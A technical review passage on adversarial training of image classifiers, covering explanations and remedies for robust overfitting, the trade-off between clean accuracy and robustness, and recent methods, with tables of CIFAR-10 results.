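Cutting the learning rate by larger factors, up to 20, made robust overfitting steadily worse. Increasing the perturbation radius made it worse up to about 10/255 and milder beyond that. Wang and colleagues' explanation for this peak is that weak attacks leave few non-robust features to memorise, while very strong attacks produce images that the trainer cannot fit even at a low learning rate.

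However, robust overfitting does not require a cut in the learning rate, as Rice and colleagues' SVHN runs had already suggested. In *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) kept the rate at 0.01 throughout, and robust test accuracy still declined on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Wang and colleagues' account is consistent with this if the trainer's advantage comes from the low rate itself rather than the change. But the account then needs a threshold that differs between datasets, as Rice and colleagues' suggestion did.

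Their remedies try to restore the balance in three ways. The bootstrapped loss keeps a second copy of the network, whose weights $\varphi$ are a moving average of the trained weights $\theta$, and penalises disagreement between the two:

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)\,\big\|\,f_\varphi(x+\delta)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. The other strategies are to cut the learning rate by less and to use a stronger training attack after the cut. Raising the training radius from 8/255 to 12/255 improved robustness at the original radius, but a radius of 16/255 reduced it.

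ReBAT combines the bootstrapped loss with the smaller cut, and ReBAT++ adds the stronger attack. The table gives accuracies in per cent for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. It includes weight averaging alone for comparison, because ReBAT uses averaged weights.

| Training method | Clean, best | Clean, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 81.61 | 84.67 | 47.51 | 42.31 |
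| Weight averaging | 83.50 | 84.94 | 49.89 | 43.83 |
| ReBAT | 81.86 | 81.91 | 51.13 | 51.22 |
| ReBAT++ | 78.71 | 78.85 | 51.49 | 51.39 |

The "best" checkpoint is the one with the highest PGD accuracy on validation images, so the last checkpoint can score slightly higher under AutoAttack. Weight averaging still left a drop of about six points, so ReBAT's success comes from its other parts. The stronger attack in ReBAT++ added little robustness and lowered clean accuracy by about three points.

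Wang and colleagues also extended training from 200 to 500 epochs, combining ReBAT with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another. Final AutoAttack accuracy rose from 50.22% to 51.32%, so robustness can keep improving late in a long run. CutMix contributed to this result, because accuracy with only CutMix and weight averaging did not decline either, going from 49.59% to 49.70%. The 34-layer Wide ResNet is a harder test because it still overfitted with weight averaging and CutMix, falling from 55.11% to 53.60%. With ReBAT and CutMix, its accuracy stayed nearly constant, at 55.75% and 55.72%, though over 200 epochs rather than 500.

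### Losing features that classes share

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, attribute robust overfitting to the network's declining use of features that classes share. Wheels, which cars and trucks both have, help the network tell a car from a frog, but they also raise its score for "truck". While the loss is high, using wheels reduces it. Once the loss is low, the remaining score for "truck" keeps it from falling further, because the one-hot label assigns that class zero probability. Training then shifts weight from shared features to class-specific ones, such as the shape of a car's roof, and the network has less to rely on when an attack disturbs the class-specific features.

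To measure this, Wei and colleagues calculated how much each feature in the network's last hidden layer contributed to each class's score on attacked test images. They then added up the positive similarities between classes, so a higher total means more use of shared features. For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, they tracked the total and the robust accuracy at three points:

| Point in training | Radius 8/255 | Radius 12/255 | Radius 16/255 |
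|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 (36.9%) | 15.6 (29.8%) | 14.4 (23.8%) |
| Best checkpoint | 25.6 (47.8%) | 18.9 (38.7%) | 17.5 (31.3%) |
| Last checkpoint | 9.0 (42.5%) | 8.7 (34.1%) | 8.4 (28.1%) |

The use of shared features fell along with robust accuracy after the best checkpoint, and both fell by less at the larger radii. At 2/255, the best and last checkpoints hardly differed. But shared features cannot fully explain the differences in robust accuracy, because at every radius in the table, the last checkpoint used fewer of them than the network at epoch 10 and was more robust.

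Knowledge distillation, which trains the network partly on a teacher network's softer predictions, preserved the shared features and mostly prevented the decline. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but distillation changes the targets for every image, so it could work by limiting memorisation instead.

Wei and colleagues also proved a version of their claim for a linear model with three classes, in which each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the others. Above a certain perturbation radius, minimising the robust loss gives the shared features no weight. Yet increasing that weight, up to the weight of a class's own feature, always makes the model more likely to answer correctly under attack. Because the proof uses the loss over the whole data distribution rather than a finite training set, it shows that lowering the robust loss can raise the robust error even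 when the model is not fitting the training images too closely.

### Sharp minima

Researchers have long linked good generalisation in ordinary training to flat minima, where small changes in the weights barely change the loss. The test loss, as a function of the weights, is roughly a shifted copy of the training loss. This shift makes little difference at a flat minimum but can raise the loss a lot at a sharp one.

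Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, examined whether this also holds for robust loss. They measured how much the loss rises, on average over test images, when every layer's weights change by a random amount $\nu$ of up to half their overall size:

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \ell\big(f_{w+\nu}(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big] - \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \ell\big(f_w(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

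Lower values mean a flatter minimum. The attack restarts after each change in the weights, since the old perturbation may no longer be the worst one. Limiting the change relative to the size of the weights also matters, because some networks make the same predictions after their weights are rescaled. Rescaling one such network changed a common alternative measure, the largest curvature of the loss, from 1,990 to either 505 or 7,936 without affecting the network's robustness.

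Stutz and colleagues also used a worst-case version, which searches for the most damaging change in the weights but allows only a very small one. In a 150-epoch CIFAR-10 run, both measures got worse as soon as robust overfitting began, so early stopping selected a flatter minimum. Across networks trained in many different ways, robust test loss had a correlation of 0.85 with the average-case measure and 0.54 with the worst-case measure.

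Flatness is less closely linked to robust error than to robust loss. During overfitting, robust test loss rose to about 4, well above the 2.3 that a uniform guess among ten classes would give, mostly because the network was very confident in its mistakes. A method can lower the loss by reducing that confidence, without correcting many answers. The flattest network in the main comparison scored 0.28 on the average-case measure and had a final robust error of 58.6%, while a less flat network, at 0.35, had an error of 53.6%.

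An intervention on flatness provides better evidence about cause. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds a second maximisation to adversarial training:

$$\min_w \max_{v \in V} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} \ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

At each step, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) attacks the images, then shifts the weights by a limited amount in the direction that most increases the loss, and uses the gradient at the shifted weights for the update. Training therefore favours weights around which the robust loss stays low. In Wang and colleagues' tests, AWP's accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.09% at the best checkpoint and 49.85% at the last, compared with 47.51% and 42.31% for standard adversarial training.

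AWP also made the minimum flatter. Stutz and colleagues found that the average-case flatness measure fell from 1.21 with standard training to 0.35, and the worst-case measure from 6.48 to 2.68 (lower is flatter). But robust training error rose from 10.7% to 43.1%, so the network fitted the attacked training images much less closely. The benefit could come from this looser fit as easily as from flatness. Weaker weight perturbations did not remove robust overfitting.

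Comparing networks that fit their training data about equally well gives mixed results. These are Stutz and colleagues' figures at the end of training:

| Training method | Robust training error | Average-case flatness | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 10.7% | 1.21 | 62.8% |
| Label smoothing | 8.0% | 0.65 | 61.2% |
| TRADES | 15.8% | 0.57 | 56.7% |

Label smoothing nearly halved the flatness measure, but its 1.6-point gain in robustness on 1,000 test images could be chance. TRADES was about as flat and much more robust. Flatness is a useful sign of robust overfitting, but the evidence that it is a cause in its own right is incomplete.

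### What theory can prove

A training method is uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the expected loss on any other example only slightly. If that change is never more than $s$, the expected gap between training and test loss is also at most $s$. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) states this result for robust loss and notes that the definition does not refer to the data distribution, so it must cover the worst case.

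Xiao and colleagues used stability to explain why the gap might grow during adversarial training. With an ordinary smooth loss, a small change in the weights produces only a small change in the gradient. With the worst-case loss $h$, a small change in the weights can switch which perturbation is the worst one, and the gradient can then jump. They proved that the jump has a limit:

$$\|\nabla h(\theta_1) - \nabla h(\theta_2)\| \le \beta\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + \eta, \qquad \eta = 2L_z\epsilon$$

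Here $L_z$ limits how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes. Now imagine two training runs whose datasets differ in a single image. In ordinary training with a convex loss, the runs do not move further apart when they process the same image. In adversarial training each such step can add up to $\alpha\eta$ to the distance between them, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. After $T$ steps on $n$ training images, the expected gap satisfies

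$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{gap}} \le L\eta T\alpha + \frac{2L^2T\alpha}{n}$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the loss changes with the weights. The term with $n$ also applies to ordinary training and shrinks as the dataset grows. The term with $\eta$ appears only in adversarial training, and more data does not reduce it. Meanwhile, the bound on the remaining training error contains a term $D^2/(T\alpha)$ that falls with further training, where $D$ is the distance from the initial weights to the best ones. The sum of the two bounds first falls and then rises, with its minimum at

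$$T^* = \frac{D}{\alpha\sqrt{L\eta + 2L^2/n}}$$

This gives a theoretical reason for early stopping, but nobody can calculate $T^*$ for a real network, and Xiao and colleagues recommend using a validation set instead.

The derivation assumes that the loss is convex in the weights, which is false for neural networks. Xiao and colleagues obtained a similar bound without convexity, but only for a learning rate that shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. An upper bound also does not prove that the gap becomes large. Xiao and colleagues did prove that for some convex functions the weights of the two runs must drift apart by an amount of order $\eta\alpha\sqrt{T} + L\alpha T/n$, but that result does not cover robust error.

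In their experiments at a constant learning rate, robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii between 2/255 and 10/255, as the theory suggests. The theory fits the usual learning rate schedule less well. The bound grows with the sum of the learning rates over all steps, and about 95% of that sum comes before the first learning rate cut, but on CIFAR-10 almost all of the decline in robust test accuracy comes after that cut. The bound also keeps growing with the radius, whereas Wang et al. and Wei et al. found milder overfitting at very large radii.

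*Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) notes that the bound rises with training time even with unlimited training images. A network's training and test losses would then coincide, so the bound must be loose in that case. The paper replaces the loss with a smoother approximation, called a Moreau envelope, which reduced robust overfitting in practice.

Other theory addresses the size of the gap rather than its growth over time. *Does Order Matter* (2026) summarises results showing that robust learning can need far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in simple data models. It also cites bounds that necessarily get worse as the input dimension grows, unless the data has additional structure. *PRBench* (2025) lists related work based on VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, which measure how flexible a class of functions is. These results help explain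 why robust test error is high, but they do not by themselves explain why it rises after reaching a minimum.

There is also experimental evidence against using simple complexity measures for this purpose. Dong and colleagues compared four measures across networks trained on true and random labels. Three did not reliably track the robust generalisation gap, and some networks trained on random labels scored as less complex than those trained on true ones. The fourth, the flatness of the robust loss, was more reliable.

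Representation complexity, the size of network needed to express a given function, may help explain why clean accuracy stays high during robust overfitting. *Does Order Matter* cites recent work that uses it, together with sudden transitions during training, to analyse how good clean generalisation and robust overfitting can occur together. One such argument might be that a network of moderate size can classify clean images well and also memorise the attacked versions of its 50,000 training images, while resisting attacks on every possible image may require a far larger network. Training could then reach a low robust training loss through memorisation and lose little clean accuracy. The argument also needs an analysis of training, because gradient descent might not find such a solution even if one exists.

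Zhang and colleagues' theory of transformers predicts when memorisation does harm. When the perturbation is small relative to the signal, their simplified model behaves much as it would in clean training. As the perturbation grows, the model's attention mechanism becomes effectively linear, and eventually the model fails on new data. This is broadly consistent with the absence of robust overfitting at small radii, although their result compares attack strengths rather than epochs.

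### Which explanations are compatible

Most of these accounts could describe parts of one process. A low learning rate lets the network memorise hard images, which lowers their loss. The intricate boundaries needed to memorise them could produce a sharp minimum. The stability bounds are also compatible with this process, since they do not specify which images or features are involved.

The remedies overlap, so their success does not show which explanation is right. Temporal ensembling, distillation and ReBAT's bootstrapped loss all train the network towards softer predictions than the one-hot labels. AWP and the successful version of MLCAT both perturb the weights. Any of these methods might work simply by stopping the network from fitting the attacked training images so closely.

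A more controlled removal of images could help settle the disagreement between Dong and colleagues and Yu and colleagues. A researcher could save a network just before the learning-rate cut and use several separately trained networks to divide the training images into three groups: those that are easy throughout, those that are hard and later memorised, and those that stay hard. The researcher could then continue training from the saved network several times, each time leaving out the same number of images from a different group, to see which group causes the decline. Another run, leaving out the same number of images chosen at random, would control for the loss of data. If Dong and colleagues are right, removing the memorised images should help most, and removing the easy ones should make little difference.

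A useful test of flatness is to compare networks that reach the same robust training error with and without a sharpness penalty. If the flatter networks are consistently more robust on new images, flatness matters beyond its association with fitting the training data less closely.

The two feature-based accounts predict different mistakes. Under Wang and colleagues' account, new errors after the best checkpoint should reverse the confusions that attacks caused during training, which probably involve similar classes such as cats and dogs. Under Wei and colleagues' account, a network that stops using wheels loses a way to tell cars from animals, so more of the new errors should be between dissimilar classes. Counting which errors increase between the best and last checkpoints, class by class, would help decide between the accounts.

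## The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness

Adversarially trained networks usually classify clean images less accurately than ordinary networks do. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) compares the two on CIFAR-10. An ordinary Wide ResNet classified 95.2% of clean test images and 0.8% of attacked ones correctly, while Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of attacked ones correctly. Researchers call this the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and they disagree about whether it is unavoidable.

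### A relation between models

The trade-off concerns what a whole class of models can achieve, for example all the networks of one architecture that some training method could produce. For a class $F$, let $r(a)$ be the highest robust accuracy among models whose clean accuracy is at least $a$:

$$r(a) = \max\{A_{\text{rob}}(f) : f \in F,\ A_{\text{clean}}(f) \ge a\}$$

A trade-off exists wherever $r(a)$ falls as $a$ rises. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were generally less robust.

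A trade-off can exist even for someone who knows the data distribution exactly, whereas robust overfitting happens within a single training run and depends on having a limited number of training images. A late checkpoint that is more accurate and less robust than an earlier one can lie well below the curve $r(a)$ rather than further along it, in which case some other model has both higher clean accuracy and higher robustness.

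### A case where the trade-off is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple classification problem in which no model can be both very accurate and very robust. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One feature usually equals the label, and $d$ others are only slightly related to it:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

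Suppose $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. A guess based on one weak feature is right only 51.2% of the time, but all 10,000 weak features together are very informative. The attacker may change every feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$, which is small compared with the weak features' standard deviation of 1.

The most accurate classifier on clean data weights each feature by the evidence it provides and predicts the sign of

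$$s(x) = 2.94\,x_1 + 0.06\sum_{i=2}^{10{,}001} x_i$$

where 2.94 is $\ln(0.95/0.05)$ and 0.06 is $2\eta$. For an input with label $+1$, the sum contributes 18 on average, with a standard deviation of 6, and the reliable feature adds or subtracts 2.94. The score is therefore almost always positive, and clean accuracy is 99.95%.

Under attack, every weak feature drops by 0.06, so its mean changes from 0.03 to $-0.03$. The sum now contributes $-18$ on average, far more than the reliable feature can offset. Robust accuracy is 0.5%. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, since a change of 0.06 cannot turn $+1$ into a negative number. Giving the reliable feature more weight while keeping the others produces something in between:

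| Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on each weak feature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.94 | 0.06 | 99.95% | 0.5% |
| 18 | 0.06 | 97.5% | 40.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 95% | 95% |

Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier faces this trade-off. A classifier with clean error $\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$, which is $19\delta$ for the $p = 0.95$ used here. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy.

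The factor of 19 arises because some attacked inputs look the same as clean inputs from the other class. Attacked inputs with label $+1$ have weak features that look exactly like those of the other class, and 95% of them have $x_1 = +1$. The same combination occurs in clean data when the label is $-1$ and the reliable feature is wrong, which is the case for only 5% of clean inputs with that label. The classifier cannot distinguish the two cases, so classifying the attacked inputs correctly means misclassifying the clean ones. Every 19 points of robust accuracy therefore require giving up at least one point of clean accuracy.

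More training data cannot overcome this limit, because it applies even to the best possible classifier. Adversarial training does improve robustness in this problem. When the weak features are slightly stronger ($\eta \ge 4/\sqrt{d}$), ordinary training gives a linear classifier above 99% clean accuracy but below 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% on both.

Real images may not resemble this problem. As a partial check, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish two of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the digit, while the robust one ignored them.

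### Boundary error and TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{clean}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that a permitted change can push across its decision boundary. For Mądry and colleagues' network, it was 41.5% (87.3% minus 45.8%).

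The equation holds only if the attacker is allowed to leave the image unchanged, because every clean error is then also a robust error. If the attacker had to rotate every image by exactly 30 degrees, the model might correctly classify some rotated images that it misclassified upright, and subtracting clean error from robust error would no longer give the boundary error. A similar problem can arise in testing if a PGD perturbation happens to correct a misclassification. Counting every misclassified clean image as a robust error avoids this problem.

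Zhang and colleagues illustrated the trade-off by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into stripes of width $\epsilon$ that alternate between two classes. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within $\epsilon$ of a boundary. A classifier that always predicts the same class has no boundaries, so its robust error is the same as its clean error, 50%.

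The split also led them to TRADES. Neither error can serve directly as a training objective, because both count mistakes and so give no useful gradient. With two classes, let the sign of $f(x)$ be the prediction and let $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. A loss $\phi(f(x)y)$ can replace the clean error. For the boundary error, Zhang and colleagues first drop the condition that the clean prediction is correct and count every input whose prediction an attack can change. The two predictions differ when $f(x)f(x')$ is negative, so

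$$R_{\text{bdy}}(f) \le \Pr\big[\exists x' : f(x)f(x') \le 0\big] \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} \phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

where $x'$ ranges over the permitted changes to $x$. The last step works for losses that are at least 1 whenever their argument is zero or negative, and dividing by a positive $\lambda$ does not affect the sign. Adding the two replacements and extending them to many classes gives the TRADES objective. With the KL divergence, the usual measure of disagreement in the second term, it reads

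$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\big\|\,f_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Standard adversarial training leaves out the first term, which rewards correct answers on clean images. The second term rewards the same answer before and after the attack, whether or not that answer is correct. This term doesn't use labels, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images.

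The weight $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues wrote as $1/\lambda$, sets how much stability counts relative to clean accuracy. At zero, TRADES is ordinary training. As $\beta$ grows very large, the model in the stripes example approaches the constant classifier. The theory holds for any positive $\lambda$ and does not pick a value, so developers choose $\beta$ by experiment. Zhang and colleagues tried ten values with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, measuring robustness under 20-step PGD with a radius of 0.031, or about 8/255. Five of the results, in per cent, were:

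| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 64.78 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 42.33 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 37.00 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 34.15 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 31.08 |

As $\beta$ rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about four, while raising it from 3 to 5 increased robust accuracy by one point and lowered clean accuracy by two. On MNIST, the same range of $\beta$ added 4.6 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points, presumably because the digits are easier to classify.

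### The case that the trade-off is not inherent

In Tsipras and colleagues' problem the classes overlap, and in the stripes example they touch. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether classes of real images also overlap or touch by measuring the distance from each image to the nearest one of a different class. In CIFAR-10, the smallest such distance was 0.212 within the training set and 0.220 between the test and training sets. Two images of different classes therefore differ by at least 54 brightness levels in some colour value, while the attacker may change each value by only eight. MNIST and a reduced version of ImageNet showed the same pattern, as did SVHN after three faulty examples out of 73,257 were removed.

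They then proved that separated classes allow a perfect classifier. Suppose that any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. For each class $i$, define

$$f_i(x) = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest point of class } i}{r}$$

and predict the class with the lowest value. For an input of class $y$, $f_y$ is 0 and every other $f_i$ is at least 2. Moving the input by less than $r$ changes each value by less than 1, so $f_y$ stays below 1 and the others stay above it. The prediction is correct for every input and every attack smaller than $r$.

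A function is locally Lipschitz if, within some radius of each data point, its value changes by at most a constant times the distance moved. The proof shows that accuracy does not require abrupt changes near the data. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off on standard image datasets comes from current training methods, which either fail to produce locally Lipschitz functions or fail to generalise.

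Their experiments suggest that the trade-off comes mainly from poor generalisation. By their measure, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 produced a network about 16 times smoother than ordinary training did. But its robust accuracy was about 93% on the training images and 43.5% on the test images. This gap suggests that the network had already overfitted, so robust overfitting may explain some of the apparent trade-off in these tests.

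Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, improved both clean and robust accuracy in several cases. With TRADES on SVHN at $\beta = 3$, clean accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. The results were less consistent on CIFAR-10. Dropout improved both scores with TRADES, but with standard adversarial training it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and slightly lowered robust accuracy. Every robust network remained at least seven points less accurate than an ordinary one.

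Raghunathan and colleagues give a different reason to think that the trade-off could disappear. Small perturbations do not change what a person sees in an image, so a person is a classifier that is both accurate and robust. They argue that the trade-off comes from learning from limited data, and show that even correct information about attacked inputs can make a model less accurate.

In a numerical version of their example, each input has three features, and the true answer is $4x_1 + 0x_2 + 4x_3$. The only training input is $(0,0,1)$, whose answer is 4. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner picks the smallest, $(0,0,4)$. Suppose the attacker can turn this input into $(1,1,0)$, whose true answer is also 4. The first model would answer 0, so robust training adds the altered input to the data. The smallest weights that fit both inputs are $(2,2,4)$.

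The new model handles the attack, but it gives the irrelevant second feature a weight of 2. If the features are uncorrelated and the average square is 1 for $x_1$ and 10 for $x_2$, the expected squared error on clean inputs rises from 16 to 44. If both average squares are 1 instead, the error falls from 16 to 8. The effect on clean error therefore depends on how new inputs vary, which can't be determined from one example. With enough varied training data, both methods would recover the true weights and the trade-off would disappear.

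Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 narrowed as they added labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues, however, had found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were very few training images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it only as the training set grew. A theoretical result by Min and colleagues (2020), which Raghunathan and colleagues cite, could reconcile the two findings. It shows that with more data the gap first widens and then closes if the attacker is weak, but never closes if the attacker is strong. The CIFAR-10 results stop at 50,000 images, so they don't show whether the gap would close completely with more data.

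Unlabelled images are a cheaper way to get more data. In robust self-training, an ordinary classifier labels a large set of new images, and a second network then trains adversarially on these along with the original ones. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) had already found that this mostly removes the trade-off in a simple curve-fitting problem. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that it removes the trade-off completely in linear regression without noise, given unlimited unlabelled data. On CIFAR-10, they used 500,000 extra images and a 28-layer Wide ResNet. The robust accuracies are under 20-step PGD with a radius of 8/255:

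| Training method | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard PGD | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images improved both scores by a wide margin, which is strong evidence that much of the trade-off comes from a lack of data. Some of the trade-off remained, however. With the same images, a network trained with ordinary self-training was still 4.6 points more accurate than the best robust network, and switching from PGD to TRADES still raised robustness and lowered clean accuracy.

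### What separation does not guarantee

Yang and colleagues prove that a perfect classifier exists, but not that training can find it. The classifier in their proof measures the distance to every possible image of each class, while a learner has only the training images. Even when the classes are as far apart as Yang and colleagues found, a new image can be closer to a training image of another class than to any of its own. Suppose that a new photograph of a cat is at a distance of 0.30 from the nearest training cat and 0.25 from the nearest training dog. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image mislabels the photograph even without an attack.

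Robust learning's greater need for data also contributes to the trade-off. Yang and colleagues cite a linear problem from Schmidt and colleagues (2018) in which each class is a Gaussian cloud around its own centre. A single labelled example can be enough for high clean accuracy, but not for high robust accuracy. The clouds overlap slightly, so the result does not apply directly to separated classes. Raghunathan and colleagues' three-feature example shows the same difficulty without overlap. The true function makes no errors with or without an attack, but the learner still fails to find it.

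Computation is another possible obstacle. Yang and colleagues mention that Bubeck and colleagues (2018) constructed a problem in which finding a classifier that is both accurate and robust takes far more computation than finding one that is only accurate.

The measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Larger collections would probably contain closer pairs, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that curated benchmarks leave out many of the ambiguous images a deployed system would receive. They expect such pairs to be too rare to affect test scores much, which seems reasonable for CIFAR-10 but is less certain elsewhere.

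Tsipras and colleagues anticipated the argument from human vision. People score lower than the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. Even if a perfect classifier exists, a network that depends on such patterns will lose accuracy when adversarial training stops it from using them.

The evidence supports a limited version of Yang and colleagues' conclusion. On standard image datasets at the usual perturbation radii, the data do not appear to rule out a classifier that is both accurate and robust. However, a developer with 50,000 training images and current methods still faces a trade-off between the two.

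### Recent methods

Two recent methods try to improve both scores by changing how a network's outputs respond to a perturbation. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, compared the outputs of an adversarially trained network before and after an attack. The outputs changed less on images where the attack succeeded than on those where it failed. They took this to mean that the network had become too insensitive to perturbations of hard images, leaving the decision boundary too close to those images. The outputs could also have changed less because an image near the boundary needs only a small change to cross it. Their method, RPAT, adds a penalty that encourages the outputs to change evenly along the path from the clean image to the attacked one, so that halfway along the path they have changed by half.

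In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images that the network classifies correctly but that an attack with less than a tenth of the usual radius can make it misclassify. Weakening the training attack on these images barely affected robustness, and a suitable strength improved clean accuracy. Weakening it on the other images clearly reduced robustness. Their method, RAAT, therefore uses a smaller perturbation for images near the decision boundary. It also attacks two altered copies of each image, such as different crops, and trains the network so that its prediction for a blend of the two matches a blend of its predictions for each.

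The table shows results, in per cent, that Wang, Ye and colleagues compiled for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity norm. Its versions of RPAT and RAAT build on ReBAT, the 2023 method that rebalances trainer and attacker.

| Method | Year | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 2020 | 81.11 | 50.09 |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 2021 | 84.06 | 49.82 |
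| ReBAT | 2023 | 82.09 | 50.72 |
| RPAT | 2025 | 82.27 | 50.75 |
| RAAT | 2026 | 82.76 | 51.65 |

RAAT beats ReBAT on both scores, but the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. Some figures come from earlier papers and others from new runs, and they vary between reports. ReBAT's original paper gave 81.86% and 51.13%, and Wang and Liu reported 82.63% and 51.00% for the same version of RPAT. The papers introducing the two newest methods share a first author, so their results are not independent evidence for each other.

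In a more controlled comparison, Wang, Ye and colleagues reran four older methods three times each on another 18-layer ResNet. Basic RAAT scored 83.69% on clean images and 47.94% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.42% and 47.72% for the strongest of the four overall, a difference of about one standard deviation. A variant with a more elaborate loss was four points less accurate than basic RAAT on clean images. It gained 0.3 points under ten-step PGD but was slightly less robust under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack.

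Larger networks still help more than these refinements. Wang and Liu's version of RPAT reached 86.76% clean accuracy and 54.97% robust accuracy on a 34-layer Wide ResNet, both about four points higher than on the small network. But Yang and colleagues reached 93.81% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, about seven points higher than RPAT on the larger network.

The compiled figures also help to distinguish the trade-off from robust overfitting. In the ReBAT paper's tests, standard adversarial training ended at 84.67% clean accuracy and 42.31% under AutoAttack. On the same architecture, distillation with weight averaging came within 0.6 points of that clean accuracy and scored 7.5 points higher under AutoAttack. Most of the robustness that standard training loses by its last epoch therefore does not have to be given up to gain clean accuracy.

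## Why the most accurate and the most robust checkpoints differ

The most accurate and most robust checkpoints of a run probably differ mainly because of robust overfitting. Late in training, robustness stops carrying over to new images, while clean accuracy still does. Training logs mostly support this explanation over a trade-off in which the network gains accuracy at the expense of robustness, although such a trade-off could play some part soon after the learning rate falls.

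### Both errors during one run

Rice and colleagues published logs of the clean and robust error after every epoch. In one CIFAR-10 run, they trained an 18-layer ResNet for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1 and then for 50 more at 0.006. Each row of the table gives test errors in per cent, averaged over ten epochs because the errors fluctuate from one epoch to the next. Epoch numbers start at 0, so epoch 100 is the first at the lower rate.

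| Epochs | Clean error | Robust error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–99 | 25.4 | 53.4 | 27.9 |
| 100–109 | 17.9 | 47.0 | 29.1 |
| 110–119 | 16.8 | 47.7 | 30.9 |
| 120–129 | 16.4 | 48.3 | 31.9 |
| 130–139 | 16.3 | 49.5 | 33.2 |
| 140–149 | 16.7 | 50.5 | 33.8 |

At the high learning rate, clean error fell from 62.4% to 26.7% between the first epoch and epoch 99, and robust error fell from 73.8% to 53.9%. After one epoch at the lower rate, clean error was 19.6% and robust error was 48.1%. Robust error reached its minimum of 46.0% at epoch 105 and then began to rise. Clean error did not reach its minimum of 15.7% until epoch 115, after which it stayed roughly level.

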